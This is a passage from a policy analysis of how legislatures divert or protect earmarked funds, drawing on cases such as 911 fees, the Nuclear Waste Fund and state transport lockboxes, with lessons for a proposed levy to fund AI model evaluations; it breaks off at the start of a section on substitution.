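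Each recipient has some connection with crime victims, so no single transfer looks like a diversion. An observer has to compare the recipients over several years and check how the new ones were funded before. Some US states have similarly stretched the uses of the phone-bill fees that fund 911 emergency calls. "AI safety" would also be easy to stretch. A fund with that purpose could pay for school lessons on chatbots or software that helps police detect faked videos, and legislators could argue that both make AI safer.

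### Collecting without releasing

In 1986 Congress imposed a tax on harbour users, based on the value of their cargo, to maintain shipping channels. The rate is now 0.125%, or $125 on $100,000 of cargo. The tax goes into the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund automatically, but Congress must appropriate the money before it can be spent, because the U.S. Code makes it available only "as provided by appropriation Acts". A companion section lets Congress pay up to 100% of the cost of maintaining harbours, but sets no minimum.

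For many years, Congress released much less from the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund than it collected in tax. The Pacific Northwest Waterways Association's *Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund* (2026) says the surplus grew to more than $9 billion and the tax helped balance the federal budget. The association represents ports, which want the money, but the government's accounts support its description. Tax revenue left in the fund reduces the deficit, while spending it on maintenance would increase the deficit.

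Congress began to reverse this in 2020. New laws let it release each year's receipts, plus a growing amount of the old surplus, without counting the money against its overall spending limits. The amount from the surplus was $600 million in 2022 and reaches $1.2 billion in 2027. Appropriations from the fund rose from $1.63 billion in 2020 to $3.47 billion in 2026.

The Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund still had $7.1 billion that Congress had not released at the end of September 2025, according to the White House's *Corps of Engineers—Civil Works* (2026). The budget office expected that to fall to $5.6 billion a year later. But the president's request for 2027 would release only about $1.75 billion from a fund expected to receive $2 billion, so the balance would rise again. The Biden administration's 2025 request for harbours was $1.7 billion, and the Trump administration requested the same amount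 for 2026 and 2027. Hill Heat's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Requests for the Army Corps of Engineers* (2025) reproduces a list of proposed savings that includes $1.07 billion labelled "Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund (HMTF) Surplus", a label that implies harbours don't need the money.

Since 2014, Congress has required the president's budget to estimate how much of the authorized depth and width of the nation's channels its request would keep open. Observers can therefore compare the unspent balance of the Harbor Maintenance Trust Fund with the amount of dredging left undone. An evaluation fund could publish a similar number, such as the share of new frontier models that its staff tested before release.

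Even money spent as intended may not return to the people who paid it. The Port of Los Angeles (2026) says that it and other "donor ports" supply more than half of the harbour fund's money and have traditionally received less than 3% of it. The fund exists to maintain harbours everywhere, so this isn't diversion, but it gives the largest payers a reason to oppose the tax.

#### The cap on the Crime Victims Fund

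Congress can use a dedicated fund's money without taking it out of the account, as it has with the Crime Victims Fund. The law directs the government to spend the fund's entire balance each year, and for the first 15 years the government paid out each year's deposits the following year. Since 2000 Congress has capped the payments. The cap stayed at or below $745 million until 2015, while the fund received a few very large fines, including $1.2 billion from the drug company Pfizer. The balance rose from $1.8 billion in 2007 to $12.1 billion in 2015.

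Until Congress sets the cap, budget officials have to assume that the fund will spend its whole balance, as the law requires. A cap in the annual spending bill therefore counts as a saving, which Congress can use to pay for other programmes in the same bill. In 2018 the cap was $4.4 billion and the saving was $10.2 billion, according to the Senate Budget Committee Republican Staff's *Changes in Mandatory Programs* (2018). The cap lasts only one year. The spending requirement then returns, so Congress can impose a new cap and count much of the same money as a saving again.

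The staff called these savings phony because, over ten years, the cap changed the timing of payments but not the total. Yet it made room for real extra spending. A larger balance also allowed a larger offset, which gave members of Congress who wanted money for other programmes a reason to keep victims' payments low. The practice appears as a large negative number beside the fund's name in the tables that accompany a spending bill. A bill introduced in 2025, the Fairness for Crime Victims Act, would stop Congress using the balance this way.

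*Crime Victims Fund*, from the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime, defends the cap as a way to keep income for victims' services stable when deposits fluctuate. This argument has some merit. Deposits dropped after 2017, and the fund paid out far more than it received until its balance fell from $13.1 billion to $1 billion in 2023. Much of the money that Congress had withheld eventually reached victims. The office also reports that the number of victims served stayed fairly constant.

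Payments from the Crime Victims Fund weren't stable. California's grant for victim services rose from $51.8 million in 2014 to $396.6 million in 2018, then fell to $87.1 million in 2024. If Congress had designed its annual cap on the fund's spending to smooth payments, the cap would have followed average deposits from the start. By January 2026 the fund's balance had recovered to more than $3.6 billion, according to the Office for Victims of Crime's *Overview*. Congress set the 2026 cap at $1.95 billion, and the Department of Justice has asked for a cap $50 million lower in 2027.

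#### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The largest unspent balance belongs to the Nuclear Waste Fund. Under a 1982 law, nuclear plant operators paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold, and the government promised to begin taking their spent fuel by 1998. The operators passed most of the cost on to customers through electricity bills. The government spent billions of dollars studying a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the Obama administration abandoned the project and Congress stopped funding it.

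The companies were still paying about $750 million a year when state regulators and the industry sued. The law required the energy secretary to review whether the fee matched the cost of disposal. With no repository planned, the department estimated that the fund would end up between $2 trillion short and $4.9 trillion in surplus. In November 2013 a federal appeals court held that this range was too wide to be useful and ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero. The fee stopped in May 2014.

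The court could stop the collection, but it didn't make the government spend or return the money already collected. By the end of September 2025 the fund had taken in $62.9 billion and spent $11.5 billion, leaving $51.4 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. Interest and other investment income had brought in $37.3 billion, far more than the $21.8 billion the companies had paid. In fiscal year 2025 the fund earned $1.9 billion and supplied $11.7 million for work on waste.

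Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces the background to a House hearing, counts more than 99,000 tons of spent fuel still at 75 sites in 33 states, growing by about 2,000 tons a year. About a quarter of those sites no longer have a working reactor. Electricity customers have paid for a repository that doesn't exist, and the companies have successfully sued the government for the cost of storing the fuel it promised to remove. The Treasury pays those damages out of general revenue, so taxpayers bear the cost. The American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion* reports that the government estimated its remaining liability at that amount as of September 2024.

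An observer could have noticed the problem long before 2013 by comparing the fund's annual spending with its income. A large balance can hide a failed programme, and this fund looked healthy for years because its balance was growing.

### Keeping the difference

British employers pay an apprenticeship levy of 0.5% on the part of their annual pay bill above £3 million. Since the levy began in 2017, employers in England have had online accounts to pay for training. Money they don't use expires, after two years under the original rules.

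The tax office collects the apprenticeship levy with income tax, but the Treasury sets the apprenticeship budget separately and doesn't have to match it to the amount raised. In 2024/25 the levy raised about £4.1 billion. The budget for England was about £2.7 billion, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland received roughly another £500 million through the usual funding formula. The Treasury kept the rest, more than £800 million.

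The government kept the difference between the levy's receipts and the training budgets without a sweep, because that money never entered a dedicated account. It also did not take back money promised to apprentices, since Parliament never promised them the whole yield. An employer that looks only at its own account sees expired money and may assume that the government spends it all on training elsewhere, although it spends only part of the money that way. To see the gap, someone has to subtract the training budgets from the tax office's receipts.

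The Treasury can reasonably say in its defence that it bears the risk of a bad year, because a training budget fixed in advance doesn't shrink when payrolls do. It would deserve some reward for that risk if bad years were as common as good ones, but wages rise in most years, and the levy's receipts have grown faster than the training budget.

The same thing could happen to a fixed-rate levy on training compute. If training runs grew, ministers could leave the evaluators' budget unchanged and keep the extra revenue. A cost-recovery fee avoids the problem if the law returns any excess to the payers, as the EU does with its fee on large online platforms.

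### Cutting the cap

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has faced both a cut to its legal funding cap and a refusal to request its money. Congress created the bureau after the 2008 financial crisis to police lenders, and tried to protect it from yearly budget fights by funding it through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each quarter the Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the bureau's director decides is "reasonably necessary". The law originally capped the yearly total at 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

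A payday lenders' trade association challenged this arrangement in a lawsuit over a rule that limited lenders' attempts to withdraw money from borrowers' accounts. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the rule, holding that the bureau's funding was unconstitutional because Congress had given up its control over public money. The ruling also threatened everything else the bureau had done.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision 7–2 in May 2024 because the bureau's law named both the source and the purpose of the money. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out that the first Congresses had let the customs service and the post office spend from the money they collected. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the law let an agency escape the control the Constitution gave Congress.

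The ruling allowed Congress to fund the bureau this way but didn't oblige it to keep doing so. In 2025 Republicans used a reconciliation bill to cut the cap on the bureau's funding. Their first version in the Senate would have cut it to zero, but the parliamentarian advised that this broke the rules for such bills. They then set the cap at 6.5%, which President Trump signed into law in July. The maximum for that year fell from about $823 million to $446 million, while the bureau's legal duties stayed the same.

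Anyone who reads the law can see a change of this kind, so it is less misleading than a cap that Congress presents as a saving. Congress can also make such a change quickly. The parliamentarian's ruling stopped Congress from abolishing the CFPB's funding with 51 votes, but cutting it by nearly half needed only 51. All 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee are backing a bill that would restore the funding and lock it in (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*).

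### Refusing to request the money

The bureau's funding is also vulnerable because the transfer begins with a request from the director. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, also became the bureau's acting director. He told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because its balance of about $712 million was already excessive.

By the autumn the balance was running down, and the administration produced a legal reason to request nothing. By law, the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that "earnings" meant profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, when rising interest rates increased the interest it paid to banks. Vought adopted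 the opinion and said he could not lawfully request any money.

Suppose the Federal Reserve receives $150 billion in a year and pays $170 billion in interest. If "earnings" means revenue, the bureau can draw its full amount from the $150 billion. If it means profit, the Federal Reserve has a $20 billion loss and the bureau gets nothing.

The law firm Ballard Spahr supports the administration's reading. Its *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argues that the revenue reading ignores accepted accounting principles and relies too much on the bureau's past practice. The firm also sees a constitutional problem in a source of money that stays available however much the Federal Reserve loses. It says the bureau can ask Congress for an appropriation if it needs more money.

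Three federal judges have rejected that reading. One of them, Judge Amy Berman Jackson, ruled on 30 December 2025 in a case that the bureau's staff union had brought against mass layoffs. She held that earnings are everything the Federal Reserve takes in before expenses, and wrote that a halt in funding "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau". On 9 January 2026 Vought made his first funding request, for $145 million to cover that quarter. The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026) says this was a little more than half of what the bureau used to need.

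A second judge agreed with Jackson in March, and a third, Judge Ann Aiken in Oregon, ruled for a group of states in September 2026. The National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* sets out her reasons. She reasoned that the administration's reading deducted only interest expenses, which isn't how profit is normally calculated. It would also have made the bureau's income depend on interest rates, when Congress had wanted a steady source. Aiken held that the law requires the director to request what the bureau reasonably needs, and that Vought had usurped Congress's power over public money by refusing to do so.

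The bureau hasn't appealed any of the three rulings. Aiken declined to order funding for the 2026 fiscal year because only days of that year remained. She decided the case anyway, since the Federal Reserve could lose money again and revive the dispute.

The CFPB's work did not recover when its funding was restored. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an appeals court blocked the administration's plan to fire nearly two-thirds of the staff. The number of employees still fell from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026, according to Government Accountability Office figures cited in Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*. The GAO also found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of companies. Between April 2025 and October 2026 the bureau brought one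 enforcement action, in which it fined the company $1. It had previously brought about 29 a year.

The bureau describes this as a change of priorities. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift in the Bureau's Regulatory*, its latest report to Congress says that it now concentrates on cases with identifiable victims and measurable losses. New leaders are entitled to change an agency's priorities, but Vought went further and told a House committee in July that the bureau shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. He left the following month, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became acting director.

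No other programme received the money, so this was not diversion in the usual sense, but the intended work still stopped. The accounts would have shown only a low request. To detect the problem, an observer would have needed to compare the request with the legal maximum, and then look at staff numbers and completed examinations.

An AI evaluation fund with a standing appropriation could still go without money if its director had to request each payment. A president who disliked the tests could appoint a director who requested nothing. The law could prevent this by making payments automatic, but a hostile director could still leave the money unspent.

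### When diversion is reasonable

An emergency is the best argument for taking dedicated money. When New York moved its $90 million, the alternative was deeper cuts to services such as schools and health care, and few voters would have ranked home insulation above those. Earmarks reflect the priorities of the year legislators passed them, and a government that could never revisit those priorities would govern badly in a crisis. However, an emergency justifies a loan better than a sweep, because emergencies end. It also can't justify the harbour surplus, which built up in good years as well as bad.

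Some earmarks outlive their purpose. After a flood devastated Johnstown in 1936, Pennsylvania put a temporary 10% tax on alcohol to pay for the recovery. The tax had raised enough by the early 1940s, but the state kept it. The rate is now 18%, and the proceeds go to the general fund. The state had no reason to keep spending the money on Johnstown, but the honest course would have been to repeal the tax or pass it again as an ordinary one, so that drinkers knew what they were paying for.

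The Crime Victims Fund raises a different doubt, because its income depends on how many large companies prosecutors convict rather than on how many people need help. The Congressional Research Service mentions the option of abolishing the fund and paying for victims' services through ordinary appropriations, because the payments might then be more consistent.

An AI evaluation fund is unlikely to become unnecessary soon, but parts of its work could. Evaluators might find a cheap, reliable test for a danger that once took months to assess, or the law might reserve money for a type of model that nobody makes any more. Moving that money to other evaluation work would be sensible, but using it to cover a shortfall in the general budget would be diversion. Developers still paying for tests that had ended would have a good case for a refund.

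## Which legal protections have stopped diversion

Legislators have tried to protect dedicated money with measures ranging from a label on a phone bill to a clause in a state constitution. The designers of an AI evaluation fund would probably copy one of these measures, so it matters what happened to the money before and after each one took effect.

### A label, an annual report and a penalty

Almost every US state adds a charge to phone bills to pay for 911, the emergency number. The charge averages about $1 a month for each line and raised $4 billion in 2023. A 2008 federal law lets a state collect the charge if the state spends the money "only in support of 9-1-1 and enhanced 9-1-1 services", and requires the FCC to tell Congress every year which states have spent it on something else. According to the FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024), rules in force since October 2021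 allow states to spend the money only on supporting 911 services and running the centres that answer the calls. A state that diverts the money can lose federal grants for its 911 system.

The FCC's reports give these totals.

| Year | Fees diverted | Share of all 911 fees | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $128.9 million | about 5% | 6 states |
| 2017 | $285.0 million | 9.7% | 6 states and 1 territory |
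| 2018 | $197.9 million | 7.6% | 5 states |
| 2019 | over $200 million | 6.6% | 5 states |
| 2021 | $198.4 million | 5.68% | 3 states |
| 2022 | $205.4 million | 5.33% | 3 states |
| 2023 | $215.7 million | 5.35% | 3 states |

The share of fees diverted has fallen by almost half since 2017, but much of the drop seems to come from how the FCC counted one state. For 2017 it attributed $170.9 million in diversion to New York, according to *The 411 on New York's 911 Skim* from the Empire Center, a New York think tank. That was most of what the state's surcharge raised. For 2023 the FCC counted only the 41.7% of the surcharge that state law sends to the general fund. It left out the rest because New York hadn't shown how it spent the money. Counted the same way, New York's diversion in 2017 would have been about $80 million, and the national total would have been about $195 million, or less than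 7% of fees.

The share of fees diverted kept falling after 2018 because states collected more. Total fees rose from $2.6 billion in 2018 (FCC, 2019) to $4 billion in 2023, while the amount diverted rose from $197.9 million to $215.7 million.

The number of states diverting 911 fees fell. The FCC listed Illinois and New Mexico as diverters for 2016 and found that Montana and Rhode Island had moved 911 fees into their general funds in 2017. None of the four is still on the list. Rhode Island, which diverted $11.4 million in 2017, has since October 2019 put all of its surcharge into a restricted account that pays only for its 911 agency. West Virginia received none of the $109 million in federal 911 grants awarded in 2019 because it was a diverter, according to NGA's *Where Your 911 Fees Actually Go* (2026), an article from a supplier of emergency-call technology. The FCC listed both West Virginia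 and New Mexico for 2020 but neither for 2021. Bad publicity and the lost grants probably helped, and these states had little money at stake.

New York, New Jersey and Nevada have continued diverting 911 fees because their own laws authorize the spending. Communications Daily's *State 911 Fee Report Shows Less Diversion, More Work to Do* (2019) noted that all five states on the 2018 list of diverters, including these three, had diverted fees before. These three were also the only diverters in the FCC's *15th Annual 911 Fee Report* (2023), which covers 2022.

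New York's tax law sends 50 cents of each $1.20 monthly surcharge to the general fund. The state calls the charge a "public safety communications surcharge" and argues that the federal restriction covers only fees designated for 911. Over 15 years the surcharge raised $3.1 billion, of which $1.3 billion went to the general fund. State law reserved just $10 million a year for 911 call centres. New York told the FCC that 911 service cost $1.28 billion in 2023 and that fees covered only 30% of it.

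New Jersey puts all the revenue from its 911 charge into a trust fund but lets the fund pay for other public safety work. In 2023 the state collected $131.2 million and spent $24.7 million on 911. The other $106.4 million, or 81%, helped pay for the state police, the National Guard and similar services. According to The Lakewood Scoop's *Ocean County Calls For Accountability In State's Misuse Of 9-1-1 Trust Fund*, county officials say the charge began in 2004 solely to upgrade and maintain the emergency system, and that legislators greatly widened its uses in 2013.

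Nevada has let counties spend the 911 fee on police cameras since 2017. The FCC couldn't get a reliable total from the state's returns, so it left Nevada's spending out of its sum of diverted fees. The entire $215.7 million for 2023 comes from New York and New Jersey.

The federal penalty is too small to deter these states. The 2019 grants totalled $109 million nationwide, and New York diverts more than that every year. The penalty could grow if Congress passes a pending bill to modernise 911 systems. Earlier versions would have provided $10 billion or more, but the current bill specifies no amount. If Congress divided $10 billion by population, New York would get about $600 million, or five to six years' worth of diversion. Even then, the state could reasonably decide to keep taking the surcharge money.

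An FCC commissioner conceded in 2019 that the agency could enforce the rule only by withholding grants. Warren County, New Jersey, sued the state in August 2025 to recover diverted money, according to WRNJ's *Warren County files lawsuit against N.J. over 9-1-1 fee diversion*. On 23 November 2026, a New Jersey county brought a similar claim in federal court, according to Woolston (2026), in *NJ County Accuses State Of Unlawfully Diverting 911 Funds*. If that case succeeds, the 2008 law will bind states more strongly than its penalty has.

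### A floor under general funding

The rule that protects US drug-review fees guards against a different danger, that Congress will cut the FDA's general funding as fee income arrives. Several administrations proposed fees before 1992, partly to save general revenue, but drug companies opposed the proposals. The companies accepted fees in 1992 on the understanding that the money would add to the FDA's budget.

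The law contains a maintenance-of-effort rule. The FDA must refund a year's fees unless its general appropriation for salaries and expenses is "equal to or greater than" the 1997 amount, adjusted for inflation:

minimum appropriation = 1997 appropriation × (price index for October of the previous fiscal year ÷ price index for October 1996)

The index was 158.3 in October 1996 and 315.7 in October 2024, so the multiplier for the 2026 fiscal year was 1.99. The FDA's 1997 appropriation was roughly $800 million, which gives a floor of about $1.6 billion.

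A second condition requires the FDA to spend at least as much general revenue on drug review itself as it did in 1997, with the same adjustment and a small tolerance. It spent about $148 million in 1997, so the minimum for 2026 was about $295 million. The fees may pay only for costs above that level.

Congress has kept appropriations above the first floor, and drug companies have not had their fees refunded. But the floor is now so low that staying above it is not much of a test. The FDA's general appropriation is more than $3 billion a year, and Congress could cut it by a third without the agency losing any fees. The floor rises with inflation but not with the number of new drugs, the difficulty of reviewing them or later increases in the budget.

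GAO found in 2002 that the second condition had contributed to cuts in staff and resources for the FDA's other work, because the agency had to keep up its spending on drug review while Congress did not fully fund pay rises.

A required minimum of general funding also does not protect the fees themselves. In 2013, automatic budget cuts kept the FDA from spending about $80 million of its fees until Congress released the money the following year.

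For AI, the choice of base year would matter most. Suppose a law set the floor at CAISI's current $10 million, adjusted for inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, the floor would be $11.6 million after five years. If Congress had meanwhile raised the appropriation to the $27 million that the White House requested, it could later cut more than $15 million without breaking the rule. Legislators could avoid this by using the average of the previous three years as the base, although they might then hesitate to approve any increase.

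Refunding the levy would also be the wrong penalty for cutting the appropriation. Suppose developers pay a $50 million levy and Congress cuts CAISI's appropriation from $10 million to $9 million. The evaluators would lose $51 million, and the developers would get $50 million back. Drug companies don't want their FDA fees refunded, because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA has reviewed it. An AI developer can sell a model without a government test, so it would have a reason to lobby for a small cut that triggers the refund. A better rule would keep the levy in place and automatically restore the missing appropriation, although a later Congress could repeal that rule too.

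The law should also name a substitute in case the price index is not published. As written, the FDA formula for fiscal year 2027 depends on the October 2025 index, which the government never published because of that autumn's shutdown.

### A reserve for excess fees

Fees from inventors and companies fund the US Patent and Trademark Office. From the early 1990s to 2011, Congress often barred the office from spending all the fees it collected. The rest stayed in the Treasury and helped pay for other things. In 2011, applicants paid about $209 million more than the office could spend, while it had a backlog of hundreds of thousands of applications.

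The America Invents Act of 2011 created the Patent and Trademark Fee Reserve Fund, which holds any fees the Patent and Trademark Office collects beyond its appropriation. Congress must still release the money, but it is then available "only for obligation and expenditure by the Office". For example, if the office collects $3.3 billion in a year when Congress has appropriated $3.2 billion, the extra $100 million remains legally tied to patents and trademarks.

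Senator Tom Coburn wanted to go further and let the office spend its fees without waiting for an appropriation. The Senate set his amendment aside by 50 votes to 48. Members of the appropriations committees had opposed giving up their control, and the reserve fund was the compromise.

Since then, the regular losses of the previous two decades have stopped. Congress has routinely promised the office any excess fees in annual spending laws, provided that the office first sends the appropriations committees a plan for using them.

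The automatic budget cuts of 2013 took about $148 million in fees from the patent office. The reserve did not protect this money because it was part of that year's appropriation. The office's accounts list more than $900 million in past fees as "temporarily unavailable", most of it from before 2011.

A reserve would suit a fixed-rate levy on training compute. In the earlier example, such a levy raised $337.5 million when every training run doubled in size, against a budget of $150 million. A clause like the patent office's would reserve the extra $187.5 million for evaluation, but it would not require Congress to release the money. Congress could appropriate $60 million a year and let the reserve grow without breaking the rule.

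### A standing appropriation

The Land and Water Conservation Fund is a test of what happens when Congress stops deciding each year how much to spend. Congress created the fund in the 1960s to buy land for parks and pay for outdoor recreation. Most of its money comes from offshore oil and gas, and for decades the law credited it with $900 million a year.

Until 2020, Congress had to appropriate the money each year, and it approved the full amount in only a couple of years. By then it had appropriated less than half of all the money the fund had received, leaving about $22 billion unspent. For 2020, Congress released $495 million.

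In August 2020 the Great American Outdoors Act made new deposits to the Land and Water Conservation Fund available "without further appropriation or fiscal year limitation". The fund has since received $900 million to spend each year, less automatic cuts. This is the clearest improvement of any federal example, because annual spending nearly doubled while the source of the money and its purpose stayed the same. Supporters had campaigned for full funding for many years, so the law explains most of the change, rather than a sudden rise in public interest.

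The new rule applies only to deposits from 2020 onwards, so the old balance of $22 billion still needs an appropriation. Legislators who add a standing appropriation to an existing fund should therefore expect a separate fight over the money already in it.

The law also leaves room for disputes about how to spend the money. The president proposes how to divide it among agencies and projects, but Congress can divide it differently. The Trump administration's 2026 budget proposed using part of the money for maintenance on federal land, which supporters of the fund saw as diverting it from buying land and paying for recreation.

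Congress could more easily give an AI levy a standing appropriation when it creates the levy. Budget rules treated the conservation money as new mandatory spending because the government was already collecting the oil revenue and using it elsewhere. A new levy would bring in new money to offset the new spending. If Congress waited ten years to add the appropriation, it would have to find savings to cover it.

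### Why an ordinary law cannot forbid diversion

All of the protections so far are ordinary laws, which a legislature can override by passing another law. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted the principle that "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". Without this principle, the Congress of 2027 could permanently forbid spending an AI levy on anything but evaluation, and voters in 2040 could not change the policy even by electing a completely different Congress.

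A clause forbidding amendments to the lockbox doesn't help, since a later legislature can repeal that clause too. The legislature can also leave the lockbox in place and move the money for that year by beginning a provision in the annual spending bill with "notwithstanding any other provision of law."

A statutory lockbox can make diversion more difficult. Before 2020, Congress could withhold the conservation fund's money by doing nothing, but since then it has had to pass a law to withhold it. That gives opponents time to object, and in the US Senate they may need only 41 votes to block the law. The protection is weaker against a budget reconciliation bill, as the cut to the consumer bureau's funding showed.

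Congress can also adopt procedural rules, such as one that lets any member object to a bill that spends a trust fund's money for another purpose. Members can waive such a rule, usually by the vote it specifies, and each chamber has the constitutional power to rewrite its rules.

Contracts give stronger protection. The same 1810 case arose after Georgia's legislature sold a huge area of land in a corrupt deal and the next legislature tried to cancel the sale. The Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not take the land back from later buyers, because the sale was a contract and the US Constitution stops states from impairing contracts. That clause doesn't bind Congress, but the federal government can still owe damages if it breaks an agreement, as it does to the nuclear plant operators.

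Those damages haven't got the spent fuel removed, though. A developer with a contract might likewise win a refund if Congress diverted the developer's levy, but the refund wouldn't get any safety tests done.

An evaluation agency could protect more of its money by committing it through contracts with testing organizations. Suppose it holds $150 million and signs three-year contracts worth $90 million. Congress usually sweeps money that an agency has not yet committed, so only the remaining $60 million would be easy to divert. The drawback is less flexibility, because the agency might want different tests by the third year.

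Britain has no single written constitution that could protect a fund, and Parliament can repeal any statute by a simple majority. The country once had a Road Fund, financed by taxes on vehicles. Winston Churchill, as chancellor of the exchequer, took money from it for the general budget in 1926 and 1927, and later governments abolished it. Protection for a British AI levy would therefore depend on statute, contracts and the political damage from breaking a promise.

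### Constitutional lockboxes

Many US states protect road money in their constitutions, which legislators cannot amend on their own. In Wisconsin, two successive legislatures must approve an amendment before it goes to the voters, and in Illinois, three-fifths of each house must do so. About four in five voters supported amendments protecting transport money in Wisconsin in 2014 and in Illinois in 2016.

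Wisconsin moved about $1.4 billion from its transportation fund to other uses in the decade before voters amended the state constitution, and partly replaced it with borrowed money. The constitution now bars money in the fund from being "lapsed, further transferred, or appropriated" to programmes outside the transportation department's work. The large transfers to the general budget have ended. The clause exempts programmes that already received money from the fund at the end of 2010, so it did not undo every old diversion.

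Illinois has a more broadly worded amendment, under which no money from taxes and fees on vehicles, fuel and transport "shall be expended for purposes other than as provided" in a list of transport uses. Supporters said the state had diverted $6.8 billion from roads since 2003.

The first big test concerned Cook County, which includes Chicago. The county taxed fuel, vehicles and parking, and put the money into a fund that paid for courts, jails and policing. Road-building associations sued in 2018. The county argued that the amendment didn't restrict its powers as a self-governing county, and two lower courts dismissed the case. In April 2022 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the amendment did cover the county's taxes and sent the case back to the trial court.

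The state constitution gave the county the power to choose how to spend its own taxes, so the builders needed a constitutional rule to challenge that choice. An ordinary law would have helped them far less. They also needed four years to win the right to continue their case, and the county could keep spending the money during that time.

Legislators have found ways around constitutional lockboxes, usually by changing the revenue that goes into them. Connecticut's voters approved a transport lockbox in 2018. The following year, legislators slowed a scheduled transfer of car sales tax into the protected fund. They took nothing out of the fund, but it received less than its supporters had expected.

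California's legislators repeatedly found ways around legal protections for transport money. In 2002 voters dedicated the state sales tax on petrol to transport, but the governor and two-thirds of the legislature could suspend the rule. The state used this exception in each of the next two years, and voters tightened it in 2006. In 2010 the legislature replaced the sales tax on petrol with an increase in a different petrol tax. It could use part of the new revenue to repay transport bonds, which the general fund had previously covered. Voters restricted this practice the same year, so in 2011 legislators switched to using fees on heavy vehicles to pay the debt.

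Drivers kept paying about the same amount, and the money technically still went to transport, but the general fund gained hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Legislators could similarly get around a constitutional clause protecting a levy on training compute by replacing the levy with a charge on AI revenue that the clause did not mention. To prevent this, the clause would need to protect the proceeds of any charge on AI developers that replaces the original one.

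A broadly defined purpose also gives legislators room to redirect money. The Illinois amendment counts public transport as a permitted use, so in 2025 legislators could direct interest earned by the state's Road Fund to buses and trains. Road builders objected, but passengers could fairly reply that voters had approved protecting money for transport in general, not only for roads.

A constitutional clause also makes it harder to respond to an emergency. Under a compromise Maryland voters approved in 2014, legislators can move transport money to other uses only if the governor declares a fiscal emergency and three-fifths of each house agree. A state AI fund could use the same rule and add a duty to repay the money, which the simplest form of Maryland's exception lacks.

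State constitutions can protect only state or local charges. Protecting a levy created by Congress in the same way would take an amendment to the US Constitution, which needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. The country has not ratified an amendment since 1992 and won't do so for a fund of $150 million a year. A state such as California could realistically protect its own levy, but most of the evaluation work that needs classified information would remain with the federal government.

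### Whether publicity and organised payers do the real work

Some people instead conclude from these cases that laws matter less than the people watching the money. Wisconsin's road builders helped win the state's amendment, and the drug industry won the rule on FDA funding. On this view, legislators respect an earmark when diverting the money would cause trouble, and the legal text mostly records a political victory already won.

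The evidence from 911 fees suggests that publicity does not stop diversion. Few dedicated funds have had so much official scrutiny. The FCC has named the diverting states every year since 2009, and according to NGA, every report has found some diversion, including the seventeenth, published in February 2026. New York has sent 41.7% of its surcharge to the general fund throughout that period.

Publicity seems to have worked on states that were diverting small amounts. It is also cheap, and the FCC's figures made it easier to sue New Jersey. But the annual report has not been enough to stop diversion in New York, which the FCC has identified as a diverter since the first report.

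Defenders of the argument can answer that the people who pay 911 fees are not organised. The Empire Center calculates that New York's diversion costs a family of four $24 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lobbyist. But the counties that run the call centres are organised, and they have had limited success. According to the New Jersey Association of Counties' *State House News* (2026), years of lobbying by the counties won them $10 million a year from the state for their 911 centres from 2023 to 2025, but the state halved the amount in its 2026 budget. The counties estimate that they spend $100 million a year running the centres.

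Patent applicants are a better test of whether organised payers can protect their fees, because they include some of the largest and best-advised companies in the world. They complained throughout the 1990s and 2000s, but Congress kept diverting their fees. Regular diversion stopped only after the 2011 law. Organised payers were necessary to get that law passed, but for nearly two decades they couldn't protect their fees without it.

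In 2016 New Jersey voters amended the state constitution to dedicate all fuel tax revenue to transport. Only a statute protects the state's 911 fees, and in 2023 the state used 81% of them for other things. The same governor and legislature write the budget for both, but the comparison is rough because builders and unions defend road money much more effectively than phone customers defend 911 fees. Still, legislators can redirect 911 fees in a routine budget bill, while redirecting the fuel tax would require voters' approval.

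In Illinois, the amendment gave an organised interest, the road builders, a rule that a court could enforce, and the builders had enough money at stake to pay for four years of litigation. Cook County might never have faced a lawsuit without the builders, who would probably have lost without the amendment.

AI developers would be the most organised payers because there are only a handful of them and a bill of $15 million is large enough to justify hiring a lawyer. They would notice at once if Congress spent their money on unrelated programs such as roads. They might not object if the money went unspent, particularly if the law promised to return any surplus. The nuclear plant operators had a strong interest in seeing the waste removed, yet their lawsuit reduced the fee to zero and did not produce a repository.

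Evaluators and the public have the strongest interest in seeing the tests done, so an AI levy should let someone other than the developers sue when the money goes unspent. That could be an independent verification organization contracted to run the tests, or a state whose government relies on the results. The law would also need to set a measurable duty, such as testing every model trained with more than 10^26 operations within a fixed period, because a judge can't easily decide whether an agency has spent "enough" on safety.

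## Whether earmarked money adds to total spending

Most legal protections for a levy do not cover the rest of the evaluator's budget. Congress could therefore respond to a $50 million levy by withdrawing CAISI's $10 million appropriation. Evaluators would then gain only $40 million, even though no one had violated the earmark.

### How much substitution can take

net gain = levy − general funding withdrawn

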